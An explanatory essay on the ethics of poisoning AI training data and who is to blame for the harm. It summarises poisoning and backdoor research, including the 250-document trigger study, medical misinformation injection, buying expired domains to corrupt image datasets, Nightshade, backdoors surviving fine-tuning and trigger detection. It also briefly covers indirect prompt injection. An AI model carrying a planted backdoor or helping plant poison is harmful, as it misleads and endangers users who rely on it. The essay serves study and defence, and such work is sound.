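# The Ethics of Poisoning AI Training Data and Who Is Responsible for the Harm

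## What data poisoning is and the moral questions it raises

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, so that the model behaves as the poisoner wants or works worse. The first known attack dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For most of the time since then, data poisoning was treated as a computer security problem, and the aim was to detect poisoned data and keep it out. It has more recently raised ethical questions, because some people now poison data to defend their own artwork or to obstruct an industry they object to, and a model that has learned something false can injure people who have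 no part in the dispute.

### How a model learns from data

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a machine-learning model learns from examples. The model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program shows the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. A spam filter trains on emails that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, trains on passages of text in which it has to predict what comes next. The filter learns what spam is, and the language model what a safe dose of medicine is, from the patterns in these examples, so they learn false patterns too.

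Developers, the organisations that train models, depend on the training data fairly representing what the model will meet in use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), spells out this assumption. Poisoning breaks it. A person who can change some of the examples can change some of the patterns the model learns, without touching the model, its code or the developer's computers. How much influence this gives them probably depends on the subject. A few false pages about the French Revolution compete with an enormous number of accurate ones, but a few false pages about a rarely prescribed drug may be most of what the model reads about it.

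Large language models also need far more text than any organisation could write or check by hand. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion parameters. So developers use an automated web crawl to copy large parts of the public web, then filter and select from the copy to make a training corpus, a step called curation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on tampered models, concludes that organisations must allow for planted material in any large dataset. In later stages of training, developers often collect example answers and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could also supply corrupt ones.

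### Definition and aims

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to alter how a model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The words "attack" and "adversary" reflect the defender's perspective, which suits a discipline whose job is to protect systems. But they come close to implying that poisoning is wrong, which ethics has to leave as an open question, since an illustrator who alters pictures on a personal website is also an adversary under this definition.

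Some poisoners want to make a model so unreliable overall that people stop using it. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on specially written junk mail, and it began to reject legitimate messages too.

Others want the model to do one chosen thing and otherwise work normally. They may target a particular question or picture, or they may install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The first backdoor experiment, BadNets in 2017, produced an image classifier that put any picture with a small patch into a category the researchers had picked. Later work on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off the model's refusals.

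The difference matters morally. General damage usually shows up in the accuracy measures that developers watch, and the harm is spread over everyone who uses the model. A single planted falsehood leaves those measures almost unchanged and harms only the few people whose questions bring it up. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. It may also take little material. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study in which 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. How much blame a developer deserves will depend heavily on how much the developer could have noticed.

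### What data poisoning is not

Much of what people call data poisoning does not involve training data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, for example, applies the term to the information used to operate a model as well as to train it. Many chatbots look up documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval, and someone can plant a page in the hope that a chatbot will find it. That page affects answers only while the chatbot can reach it, whereas a model trained on the page keeps what it learned after the page is gone, until the developer retrains or corrects it. ExecutiveGov reports that popular chatbots cite websites belonging to the Pravda network, a pro-Russia propaganda operation. A chatbot that cites a page has normally just looked it up, so these citations are weak evidence of what the models absorbed in training, though the same page can affect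 a chatbot in both ways.

Hidden instructions differ from data poisoning because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. A language model receives its instructions and the text it processes through the same channel, so a sentence buried in a document or web page can work as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they have used it to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account.

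Training data also contain mistakes, outdated advice and the prejudices of the people who wrote them. Vassilev and colleagues leave these flaws out of their catalogue because nobody intended them, but the line between flawed and poisoned data is not always clear. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) separates "naturally bad" data from deliberately poisoned data, and counts the output of troll farms, which mass-produce false web content, as poison. But a troll farm that writes only for human readers does not intend to affect any model. If its lies end up in a training corpus, it is to blame for lying, though hardly for data poisoning. A careless employee may also feed a model false material that someone else planted, which Sudhakar (2024) lists as a source of risk in *Subverting AI's Intellect*. In that case the employee is negligent, but the person who planted the material is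 the poisoner.

### An invented case and its parties

Suppose someone publishes several web pages that give a false maximum dose for a drug. A compiler, an organisation that gathers web text for others to use, adds the pages to a training corpus. A developer trains a language model on the corpus. A clinic builds a chatbot on the model and offers it to patients. One patient asks how much of the drug is safe, takes the amount the chatbot gives, and suffers a lasting injury. The false dose came from the model's training, not from anything the chatbot looked up.

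The case is invented, but researchers have come close to parts of it. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a simulation in which researchers implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset and obtained models that could endanger patients. Corrupting 0.001 percent of the data was enough to raise the risk significantly, according to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how another team put out information about a disease it had made up, and chatbots began to describe the disease as real. The fact that a chatbot repeats a falsehood does not show whether it learned the falsehood in training or looked it up.

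More parties stand between the false pages and the injury than the story names. Besides the poisoner, there is a host, the web company, forum or code repository that kept the pages online. The compiler decided what to gather for the training corpus. The developer decided how to filter it and what to test before release. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use with the public. It chose the product and the purpose but probably never saw the corpus. The patient is the user. If a nurse had asked the question and acted on the reply, the nurse would have been the user and the patient a bystander, hurt by a system someone else had used.

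One organisation may fill several of these roles, as when a large developer compiles its own corpus. Control may also change hands. Compilers often publish a corpus as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that some of the sites may have new owners by the time a developer downloads their content. If the compiler also publishes a digital fingerprint of each item, the developer can check that nothing has changed. That basic precaution would not have saved the patient, because the dose was false from the start.

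### Why people poison data

The story doesn't give the poisoner's motive, but malice is an obvious one. Cinà and colleagues describe how extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labelled as Jewish baby strollers, to corrupt Google's image search. Sudhakar gives the example of a disgruntled employee who wants to embarrass a firm. Others poison data for money, as when a spammer tried to skew Gmail's filter. In the clinic case, a rival drug maker might have something to gain. Propagandists want to influence the answers the public gets from models, and researchers ascribe this aim to the Pravda network.

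Protest and self-protection are harder to condemn outright, and people often confuse the two. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who discuss flooding the internet with misleading material so that future models become too unreliable to be worth building. It also describes artists who use Nightshade, an image-cloaking tool that alters a picture in ways people barely notice, so that models trained on the picture learn the wrong thing. An artist's altered picture affects a model only if somebody takes it for training, whereas the activists spread false material in order to get it into models. *Train in Vain* (2026) presents a similar method for programmers, which alters code so that it still runs but spoils the training of a model on it without permission. The paper warns, however, that indiscriminate use of the method could disrupt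 legitimate training, and it recommends openly telling readers of the dataset how it has been altered.

Researchers poison data to study the danger. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested how poisoned datasets could corrupt the work of AI systems that do science, and kept the poisoned data off the public internet in password-protected files. The team that invented a disease also meant to learn something, but it released its material publicly and left strangers exposed to the falsehood.

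Finally, a model's own makers can steer it covertly. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who hires an outside firm to do all of a model's training, and the firm poisons the model. The customer can test the model's accuracy on ordinary cases and still miss the poisoning. A clinic that buys a finished model is in much the same position. Further training may not fix the model, since researchers have found backdoors that survive both a buyer's own fine-tuning and additional safety training.

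### Senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the injury?" can mean several things. Nearly everyone involved is responsible in the causal sense, because the false dose would not have reached the patient without the host, the compiler, the developer and the clinic. Blame requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The poisoner meets all three. The compiler may well fail the knowledge condition, unless its ignorance was itself a fault, as it would be if it had ignored a warning about those pages.

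An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds the philosopher Joel Feinberg's condition that a person is at fault for a harm only if their conduct made that sort of harm likely. An overdose is a foreseeable result of posting false drug doses, even if the protester only meant to make chatbots look foolish. A protester whose garbled chess openings unexpectedly ruined a medical model would have a much better excuse, because that harm was unlikely.

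Having to answer for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. The clinic owes the patient an explanation even if it chose the chatbot with care. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that under liability, once someone is found to pay, everyone else tends to be excused, whereas accountability applies to everyone who had a part. Legal liability can exist without blame, since under strict liability a seller pays for the damage a product does whether or not the seller was at fault. Those involved also have a duty to prevent further injuries, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call active responsibility in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Once the injury is discovered, the host ought to take down the pages, the developer ought to correct the model, and the clinic ought to withdraw the chatbot, whoever was to blame.

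With so many contributors, even a thorough inquiry may fail to find one who is to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and their standard example also comes from medicine. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them eventually died. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and complacent follow-up, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Nobody had sabotaged the Therac-25, however. A deliberate wrongdoer at the start of the chain may make it easier to assign blame, but may also tempt everyone further along to deny responsibility.

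### Two kinds of gap

A patient may end up with nobody to hold responsible for either of two easily confused reasons. One is a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame even though the harm seems to call for blaming someone. Andreas Matthias raised this worry about learning machines in 2004, arguing that blame requires knowledge and control, and that people have too little knowledge of, or control over, a system that keeps learning. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes the gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that can be assigned under the leading theories and the larger amount that people's firm intuitions support. If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, there is no gap, because nobody can reasonably insist that someone must be to blame.

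In an accountability gap, by contrast, somebody is responsible, but the victim cannot find that person, prove the case, or make them answer. Da Silva sets this difficulty apart from responsibility gaps proper. (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "accountability gap" differently, for people's loss of the ability to explain decisions in which opaque software had a part.)

The clinic case as described has an accountability gap and perhaps nothing worse. The poisoner knew the dose was false and published it anyway, so the poisoner is to blame, but will escape if the pages carry no name and the host kept no records. Suppose instead that the false dose began as a pharmacist's honest misprint, that other sites copied it, and that the compiler, the developer and the clinic all took reasonable care. Then there may be no one to blame for the injury, though philosophers dispute whether such gaps in responsibility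 exist. Better records of where training data came from might identify the poisoner in the first case, but they would not make the pharmacist blameworthy in the second.

The poisoner's conduct raises three questions that need separate answers. Was it wrong to plant the false pages, and would it still have been wrong if no patient had asked about the drug? Can a good reason, such as an artist's wish to keep her pictures out of a commercial product, justify poisoning a model that strangers rely on? And who owes the injured patient an explanation or compensation when nobody can find the person who wrote the pages?

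## Experiments on how little poisoned data it takes and whether developers can detect it

Researchers can test some of the facts that affect how much blame the poisoner and the developer deserve for the patient's overdose. If changing a model took millions of false pages, someone who posted five could fairly claim to have expected no effect. If a routine test exposed every poisoned model, a developer who released one would have little excuse.

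### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner had to control some fixed percentage of a training corpus. If that were true, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1 percent of a very large corpus is more text than most people could plant. The study was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

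The researchers trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Bigger models received more clean text, as they would in practice. The poisoned documents taught the models a backdoor. If a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, the model would produce gibberish, and otherwise it would write normally. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the phrase and counted a rise of 50 on their scale as noticeable damage. They repeated every combination three times and trained 72 models in all.

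The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training data, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was about the same. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

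This result makes the size of the corpus a poor excuse for a poisoner who has posted a few hundred documents. But the study has limits. The researchers put the documents straight into the corpus, so they did not test whether a stranger's web pages would get through collection and filtering. Their largest model is small compared with the leading commercial ones. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and they warn that more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents.

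The experiment does not show that 250 pages would be enough to teach a model a false drug dose, as in the clinic case. A false dose competes with every accurate page about the drug, whereas a trigger phrase that hardly anyone uses has no clean examples to compete with.

### False medical text

The 2025 study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, which AHRQ PSNet summarises, is closer to the clinic case because the poison was medical misinformation and needed no trigger. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. They then replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles, and harmful content from the model rose by 4.8 percent. The poisoned share of the training data was about six times the share that 250 documents made up for the largest model in the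 gibberish experiment.

A single user would probably never notice a rise of 4.8 percent, but a chatbot that answers patients all day would still give a fair number of extra harmful replies. Developers and hospitals usually judge medical models by benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The more troubling result is that popular benchmarks failed to reveal the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, where the team's neurosurgeon Eric Oermann works. The clinical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign that a model is safe. It recommends testing for planted misinformation and checking answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

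This weakens the case against the clinic. If it chose its chatbot for good benchmark scores, it used the same evidence most careful buyers would have used, and it could not have detected the poisoning from those scores.

### Poisoning an image dataset for $60

Both experiments began with the false text already in the corpus. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had earlier asked whether an outsider could put it there. They noted that hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed this step was possible. They studied ten image datasets published as lists of web addresses and checked which of the domain names had expired and were for sale. They calculated that for $60 a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two public datasets of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

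The researchers tested the attack without poisoning any public dataset. They bought a few expired domain names for each dataset, returned an error message to anyone who requested an image, and counted the requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have corrupted. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model then misidentified a picture of their choosing 60 percent of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two of the datasets this way and found none.

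The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted fingerprint checks. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still lacked them. The checks also reject pictures that a site has merely resized, so a developer who enforces them strictly will throw away harmless data.

### Nightshade and Glaze

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that image generators are easier to poison than the size of their training sets suggests, because very few of the pictures show any one thing. These models had looked even harder to poison than language models because they learn from hundreds of millions of pictures. But in a widely used dataset of 600 million, only about 0.1 percent had captions containing the word "dog". Someone who wants to corrupt how a model draws dogs only has to outweigh those pictures.

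The researchers tested their image-cloaking tool on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures. Around 100 cloaked pictures were usually enough to make a model draw the wrong thing for a chosen word, such as a cow for "car". An automated classifier and 185 human participants judged the results. The damage also spread to related words, so that poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of a well-known fantasy painter. After the team poisoned 250 words in Stable Diffusion XL, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. An artist who uses the tool therefore can't confine its effects to one word, or to the company that took the picture.

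In the model trained from scratch for the Nightshade study, the number of cloaked pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the same subject, averaging about 2 percent of them. This seems to conflict with the 250-document study, where extra clean data made almost no difference. The most likely explanation is that Nightshade has to overturn something the model learns from many accurate examples, while a rare trigger phrase has little or no clean data to compete with. If so, a false drug dose should behave more like Nightshade's pictures, and doses of rarely prescribed drugs would indeed be the easiest to falsify.

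Glaze, an earlier cloaking tool, protects an artist's style from a person who fine-tunes a private copy of a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures. If it works, that person gets poor imitations and nobody else is affected, whereas Nightshade changes a shared model for all its users. The two tools also differ technically. Shan and colleagues needed 800 pictures to poison a shared model with Glaze's method.

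Neither tool gives lasting protection. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in follow-up research the protection weakened once trainers adapted their methods or applied simple processing to the pictures first. Artists are at a disadvantage because a picture online keeps the cloaking it had when posted, while trainers can keep improving their methods. Weak protection also means less danger to strangers, but an artist who expects the tool to work can't reasonably defend using it by saying it would probably fail.

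### Whether poison survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further before release, teaching it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools, usually with data they control. If this further training removed the effects of poisoned web data, most of the worry about that data would go away.

In a small test, Souly and colleagues gave a model of 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Further training on examples of answering in English cut the backdoor's success almost to zero. This result is encouraging, but the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose examples that corrected it. A developer who does not know which behaviour someone has planted could do the same only by luck or by covering the obvious possibilities.

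Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a more realistic experiment. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned, then trained them further on clean data to turn them into agents, systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when it encountered the trigger. The team gave the agent each test request 32 times and counted the attack on that request as successful if the command appeared at least once.

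When poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, the backdoor survived. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's own request, the largest model issued the command on 92.7 percent of requests and the smallest on 13.1 percent. When the trigger was a strange string of characters that someone would have to put in front of the agent, the rates were 10.5 and 2.1 percent. Models without poison never issued the command. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on tests of general ability, averaging 58.5 percent against 58.3 percent at the largest size, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

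However, 0.1 percent of this corpus is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in 250 documents. When the researchers cut the amount to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single training run with the strange-string trigger. A similar number of tokens made every model in the 250-document study produce gibberish. The behaviours differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that clean training removes most, but not all, of the effect of a small amount of poison. The remaining effect may be enough for a poisoner if thousands of people use the agent.

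Larger models were more vulnerable in every setting the team tried. The team expects commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this. They planted only a fixed command, so it is unknown whether a subtler behavior would last as well.

### Finding and removing it

A developer can look for poison in the data before training, limit its influence during training, or inspect the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences this way and describes those in the last group as relying on a small set of data known to be clean.

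Developers can filter their training data, but a filter has to be almost perfect if a few hundred documents can do damage. Hu and colleagues add that a filter that looks for odd patterns will catch little of the poison written as ordinary text. In practice, filters test for form much more than truth. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that a public pipeline for cleaning code let through nearly as much of a poisoning service's output as of genuine code.

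Inspecting the finished model sometimes reveals the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers. They worked with roughly the information an outside auditor would have. They had the model's parameters and an idea of the bad behaviour to look for, but not the training data or a clean copy for comparison. The best method was a crude search that tried about 24,000 words and pieces of words one at a time and ranked them by how often each brought out the bad behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

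That result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An auditor looking for an unknown phrase of several words has no such list. Three more sophisticated searches never found the trigger. Some backdoors do not depend on a special word. One in the collection made the model speak badly of a famous person whenever that person came up, and the researchers believe this kind of search would miss it unless the auditor already suspected who the target was. False alarms were also common, because many models misbehave in response to random words that nobody planted.

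Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points in some poisoned models, while scores on other benchmarks barely changed. The researchers found this shift by comparing each poisoned model with a matching clean one. A buyer would not have the clean model, which limits any use of the shift as a warning sign.

Attempts to remove backdoors went no better. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model in the hope that the backdoor is confined to a small part of it. For backdoors that switched off refusals, deleting half of certain components cut the success rate from about 21 percent to 10 percent or less, but the models lost roughly a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. Backdoors that turned the model's tone negative were harder to remove. After the team deleted 90 percent of those components, the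 models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, and the backdoor fired more often than before.

All these models received their poison in fine-tuning, where it made up 1 to 10 percent of the examples, a far larger share than anyone could expect to plant in a web crawl. Poison from a crawl may be harder to find. One existing detector repeatedly trains a model on clean data and tracks how its parameters drift. According to *BackFlush* (2026), it treats poison from the earliest stage of training, when the model learns from web text, as normal.

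### Research agents and planted datasets

In a July 2026 experiment, reported in *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah asked three AI agents, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to research five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. For each topic, the researchers altered a genuine dataset and placed the false version where the agents could find it. Across 450 runs, the agents reached the planted conclusion without any caveat 49.56 percent of the time and flagged the manipulation 6 percent of the time. Sometimes they doubted the genuine dataset and trusted the altered one.

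The poisoned data was research data that the agents looked up and analysed, not their training data, so the models themselves did not change. The paper calls this indirect data poisoning, but in the terms of the clinic case it is poisoning of retrieved data.

They then tried two remedies, with 150 runs for each. When told to behave like a rigorous scientist, the agent still reached the planted conclusion in 16.67 percent of runs. When told to audit where a dataset came from, by looking for papers that cite it, comparing it with related data and checking for statistical oddities, it never reached that conclusion, though it still used the false dataset in some way in 40 percent of runs. An audit like this is practical when an agent is deciding whether to trust one dataset. A developer with hundreds of billions of tokens cannot check each page this closely, and a poisoner who knew about the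 audit might prepare for it.

### When poisoning became foreseeable

After February 2023, a developer could not reasonably claim that poisoning through the public web was unforeseeable. Researchers had known since 2006 that corrupted data could mislead a learning program, but a developer could still say that nobody had shown how an outsider could tamper with a training set as large as those collected from the web. That month, Carlini and colleagues published an inexpensive way to do it. They also found that false edits to Wikipedia, which is widely used to train language models, could end up in the copies that developers download, so the risk applied to text as well as images.

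A later date is fairer for the patient's kind of injury, because Feinberg's condition concerns the sort of harm that occurred, which here was medical. *Nature Medicine* published the medical study in January 2025, and from then on developers of medical chatbots had specific warning, including that benchmarks would not help. Some would put the date earlier, because anyone who sells medical advice drawn from the open web should expect some of it to be false. That view is reasonable, though it rests on common knowledge about the web, not on experiments. After the 250-document study in October 2025, developers could also no longer argue that the corpus was too big for a few pages to matter.

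These dates apply to each decision a developer makes. Training a model in 2022 without fingerprint checks may have been excusable, but continuing to offer it to clinics in 2026 without new tests is a separate decision, made after years of warning.

Foreseeing that somebody may poison a corpus is different from foreseeing a particular false page. Foreseeing the general risk is enough to require developers to take precautions, but it doesn't make them to blame for every false page that gets through.

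### What a careful developer can prevent

No method available in late 2026 lets a developer certify that a model trained on web text is free of poison. Hughes and colleagues say that nothing they tried reliably finds every backdoor, even though they were looking for heavy doses. Fingerprint checks cannot catch text that was false from the start. Further training on clean data weakens small doses. Doing all of this lowers the risk, but nobody can yet say by how much.

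Preventing harm from poisoned data is easier than preventing the poisoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that, since nobody can guarantee clean data, the practical defence is to monitor what an agent is about to do, confine it, and ask a person before it takes a risky step. For a medical chatbot, the equivalent is to check any dose it gives against a drug reference before the patient sees it. This check does not require finding the false pages or knowing whether the error came from a poisoner or a pharmacist's misprint. A developer or clinic that left it out would have a hard time defending itself by saying the poison was undetectable, because the wrong dose could have been detected.

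## Measurements of poisoned material in real training data

Outside the laboratory, a poisoner depends on other people's software to get poisoned material into the training data. In the clinic case, someone publishes the false dose, a crawler copies the page, the page gets through curation, the model learns the dose, the chatbot repeats it to the patient, and the patient acts on it. The poisoner has caused the overdose through the training data only if all six steps happened. A page that no crawler copied cannot have poisoned a model, though it may still have misled a human reader.

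Studies of real training data usually establish two or three of these links, and journalists tend to assume the rest. Retrieval is also easy to mistake for training.

### The odds of reaching a training corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text would get into training data if outsiders added it to other people's web pages. The researchers worked on stored copies to avoid affecting live sites. Only 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had room for such text. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 72 percent of their additions, and a recent public set of curation filters kept 5.5 percent of those. Together, these figures imply that added text could get through on about 0.13 percent of the pages in the crawl, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one recent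 public corpus. The estimate does not show that anyone has done this.

The team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with measured amounts of poison favouring one of two rival companies, and the models came to favour that company too. Further training on clean example conversations removed much of the bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained their backdoor better. Size may affect a hidden trigger differently from an opinion about a well-known company, which ordinary text can contradict.

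### Protest tools on the open web

In a study published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for poisoned data that protesters had put online. They first examined what people say about poisoning, collecting 931,640 Reddit posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 21 communities that support, oppose or argue about AI and four that discuss it in general. Using a keyword search and a language model whose labels they checked against human readers, they identified 3,312 posts about a concrete action against AI, such as blocking crawlers or boycotting a product. Only 151 of these (4.6 percent) concerned data poisoning.

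That figure is low partly because the team put Nightshade in a separate category for image cloaking, although its purpose is to corrupt models. Including the 465 mentions of Nightshade would make the count several times higher. However, most of the posts about cloaking, poisoning and traps for crawlers only discussed the tools. The people interested in these tools also don't seem unusually hostile. Within the same community, and allowing for how much each person posted, those who wrote about anti-AI actions were less likely than others to post abuse.

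The team then examined Poison Fountain, a service that appeared in December 2025 to obstruct the training of AI models. Website owners can pass crawlers on to it, and it generates new text or code for every request. The researchers collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026 and read 322 of them closely, looking for false statements, broken logic and commands that do not exist or that the code misuses. They found at least one defect in 66.5 percent of the code samples and 69.6 percent of the text samples. One fluent sports report covered a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros.

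The researchers ran Poison Fountain's code through the public curation process that prepared the data for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs. Of the samples, 93.6 percent passed, compared with 95.0 percent of real code from public repositories. Among those that passed, 65.2 percent were defective, almost the same share as before curation. For text, one process kept 0.1 percent, another 13.0 percent and a third 50.8 percent, and none rejected it for being false. StarCoder2 drew on code repositories, while Poison Fountain serves its material to web crawlers, so somebody would have to upload its code to a repository before this process could pick it up.

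The team searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to build many training corpora, and found 564 distinct documents from protest tools in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. Of these, 14 came from Poison Fountain and 550 came from two crawler traps, sites that lead a crawler through endless generated pages to waste its time. Someone can run a trap without intending to alter any model, so most of the 564 documents are not clearly data poisoning, though nonsense in a corpus may do some damage regardless of intent. All three sites belonged to the tools' own developers. The archive contained nothing from an independent site that used Poison Fountain. AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish what these collect, so the true total could be much larger.

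The researchers also checked FineWeb, a finished training corpus built from Common Crawl. They searched two of its crawls, which together hold more than 443 million documents, and found one page of gibberish from a crawler trap. They could not have found Poison Fountain there, because the corpus ends in June 2025. They showed that the gibberish page had been published, crawled and kept after curation. They showed that Poison Fountain's material had been published and crawled, and that its code would probably survive curation. They trained no model on any of this material, and 14 documents is far fewer than the few hundred that produced a backdoor in the laboratory.

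### State propaganda in Common Crawl

Governments publish far more than protesters do. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council think tank published *Pravda in the pipeline*, a search for propaganda in the same archive, Common Crawl. It found that the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language site of the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny share of a monthly crawl, which contains roughly two billion items. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers about Russian foreign policy. That could be true for subjects that hardly anyone else covers, but the count shows only that the pages were published and crawled.

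The lab also tested for learning. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the first sentence of an article to see whether the model would produce the rest. The model's training data stop in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the lab had to use older propaganda. Llama reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which spread a false story about American-Ukrainian biological laboratories. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the lab got nothing back from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Being in the archive was evidently not enough. (A model can absorb a claim without memorising an article's wording, so Doppelgänger may have had some effect that this test would miss.)

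Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that circulate state media under other names, had even less success. Common Crawl had indexed many of its sites, but the article pages the lab checked contained no text. Common Crawl did capture press releases from Glassbridge sites, and Llama reproduced one about a Chinese state documentary almost verbatim. Press releases normally go to many sites at once, so the model may well have learned it from another site.

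The RT article is the most complete case in the audit because it was published and a model then learned from it. However, it is a poor example of data poisoning because nothing suggests RT published it to change a model.

Counting pages by web address can overstate or understate the amount of poisoned material. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found millions of documents in Common Crawl from 306 domains thought to belong to the Pravda network, but judged only 2.68 percent of them to be outright propaganda. Some dated from 2013, and a third were in Slovak. The list of domains probably included ordinary newspapers, since "pravda" means "truth" in several languages and papers in Slovakia and Ukraine use the name.

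A search by web address can also miss most of the propaganda in a dataset, because other sites copy it. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched by wording instead. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the public corpus CulturaX, to articles that the Chinese government had scripted or chosen for a study app. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites.

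Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of state media. The models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 percent, which suggests that they had seen the phrases in training. The team then trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled media articles on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The team also found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more positively when asked in Chinese than in English.

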